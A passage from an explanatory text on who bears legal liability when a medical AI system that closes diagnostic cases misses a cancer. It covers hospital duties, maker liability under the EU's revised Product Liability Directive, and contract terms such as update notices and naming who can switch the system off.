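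The principle does not hold if the AI closes a case that nobody reads, because no clinician has made a diagnosis. The hospital then has to defend its own decisions, such as allowing the AI to close cases, its choice of threshold and its response to warning signs. If a known scanner problem had increased the number of missed cancers for three months, the hospital's failure to respond could matter more in court than the original error.

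The maker may also be liable if the software was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes such claims easier by treating software as a product. But one missed cancer does not prove a defect, since even a good model has a known error rate. The claim would be stronger if the software performed worse than the maker had stated or an update had introduced a fault, and weaker if the hospital had used the software on an unsupported scanner or changed the threshold against the maker's instructions.

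It is still uncertain how courts will divide responsibility in these cases, so a hospital should set out the practical duties in its contract with the system's maker. The maker should announce every update in advance, report faults found at other hospitals and hand over the records needed to investigate an error. The hospital should tell the maker when it changes its scanners or staining methods, and name the person who can switch the system off.
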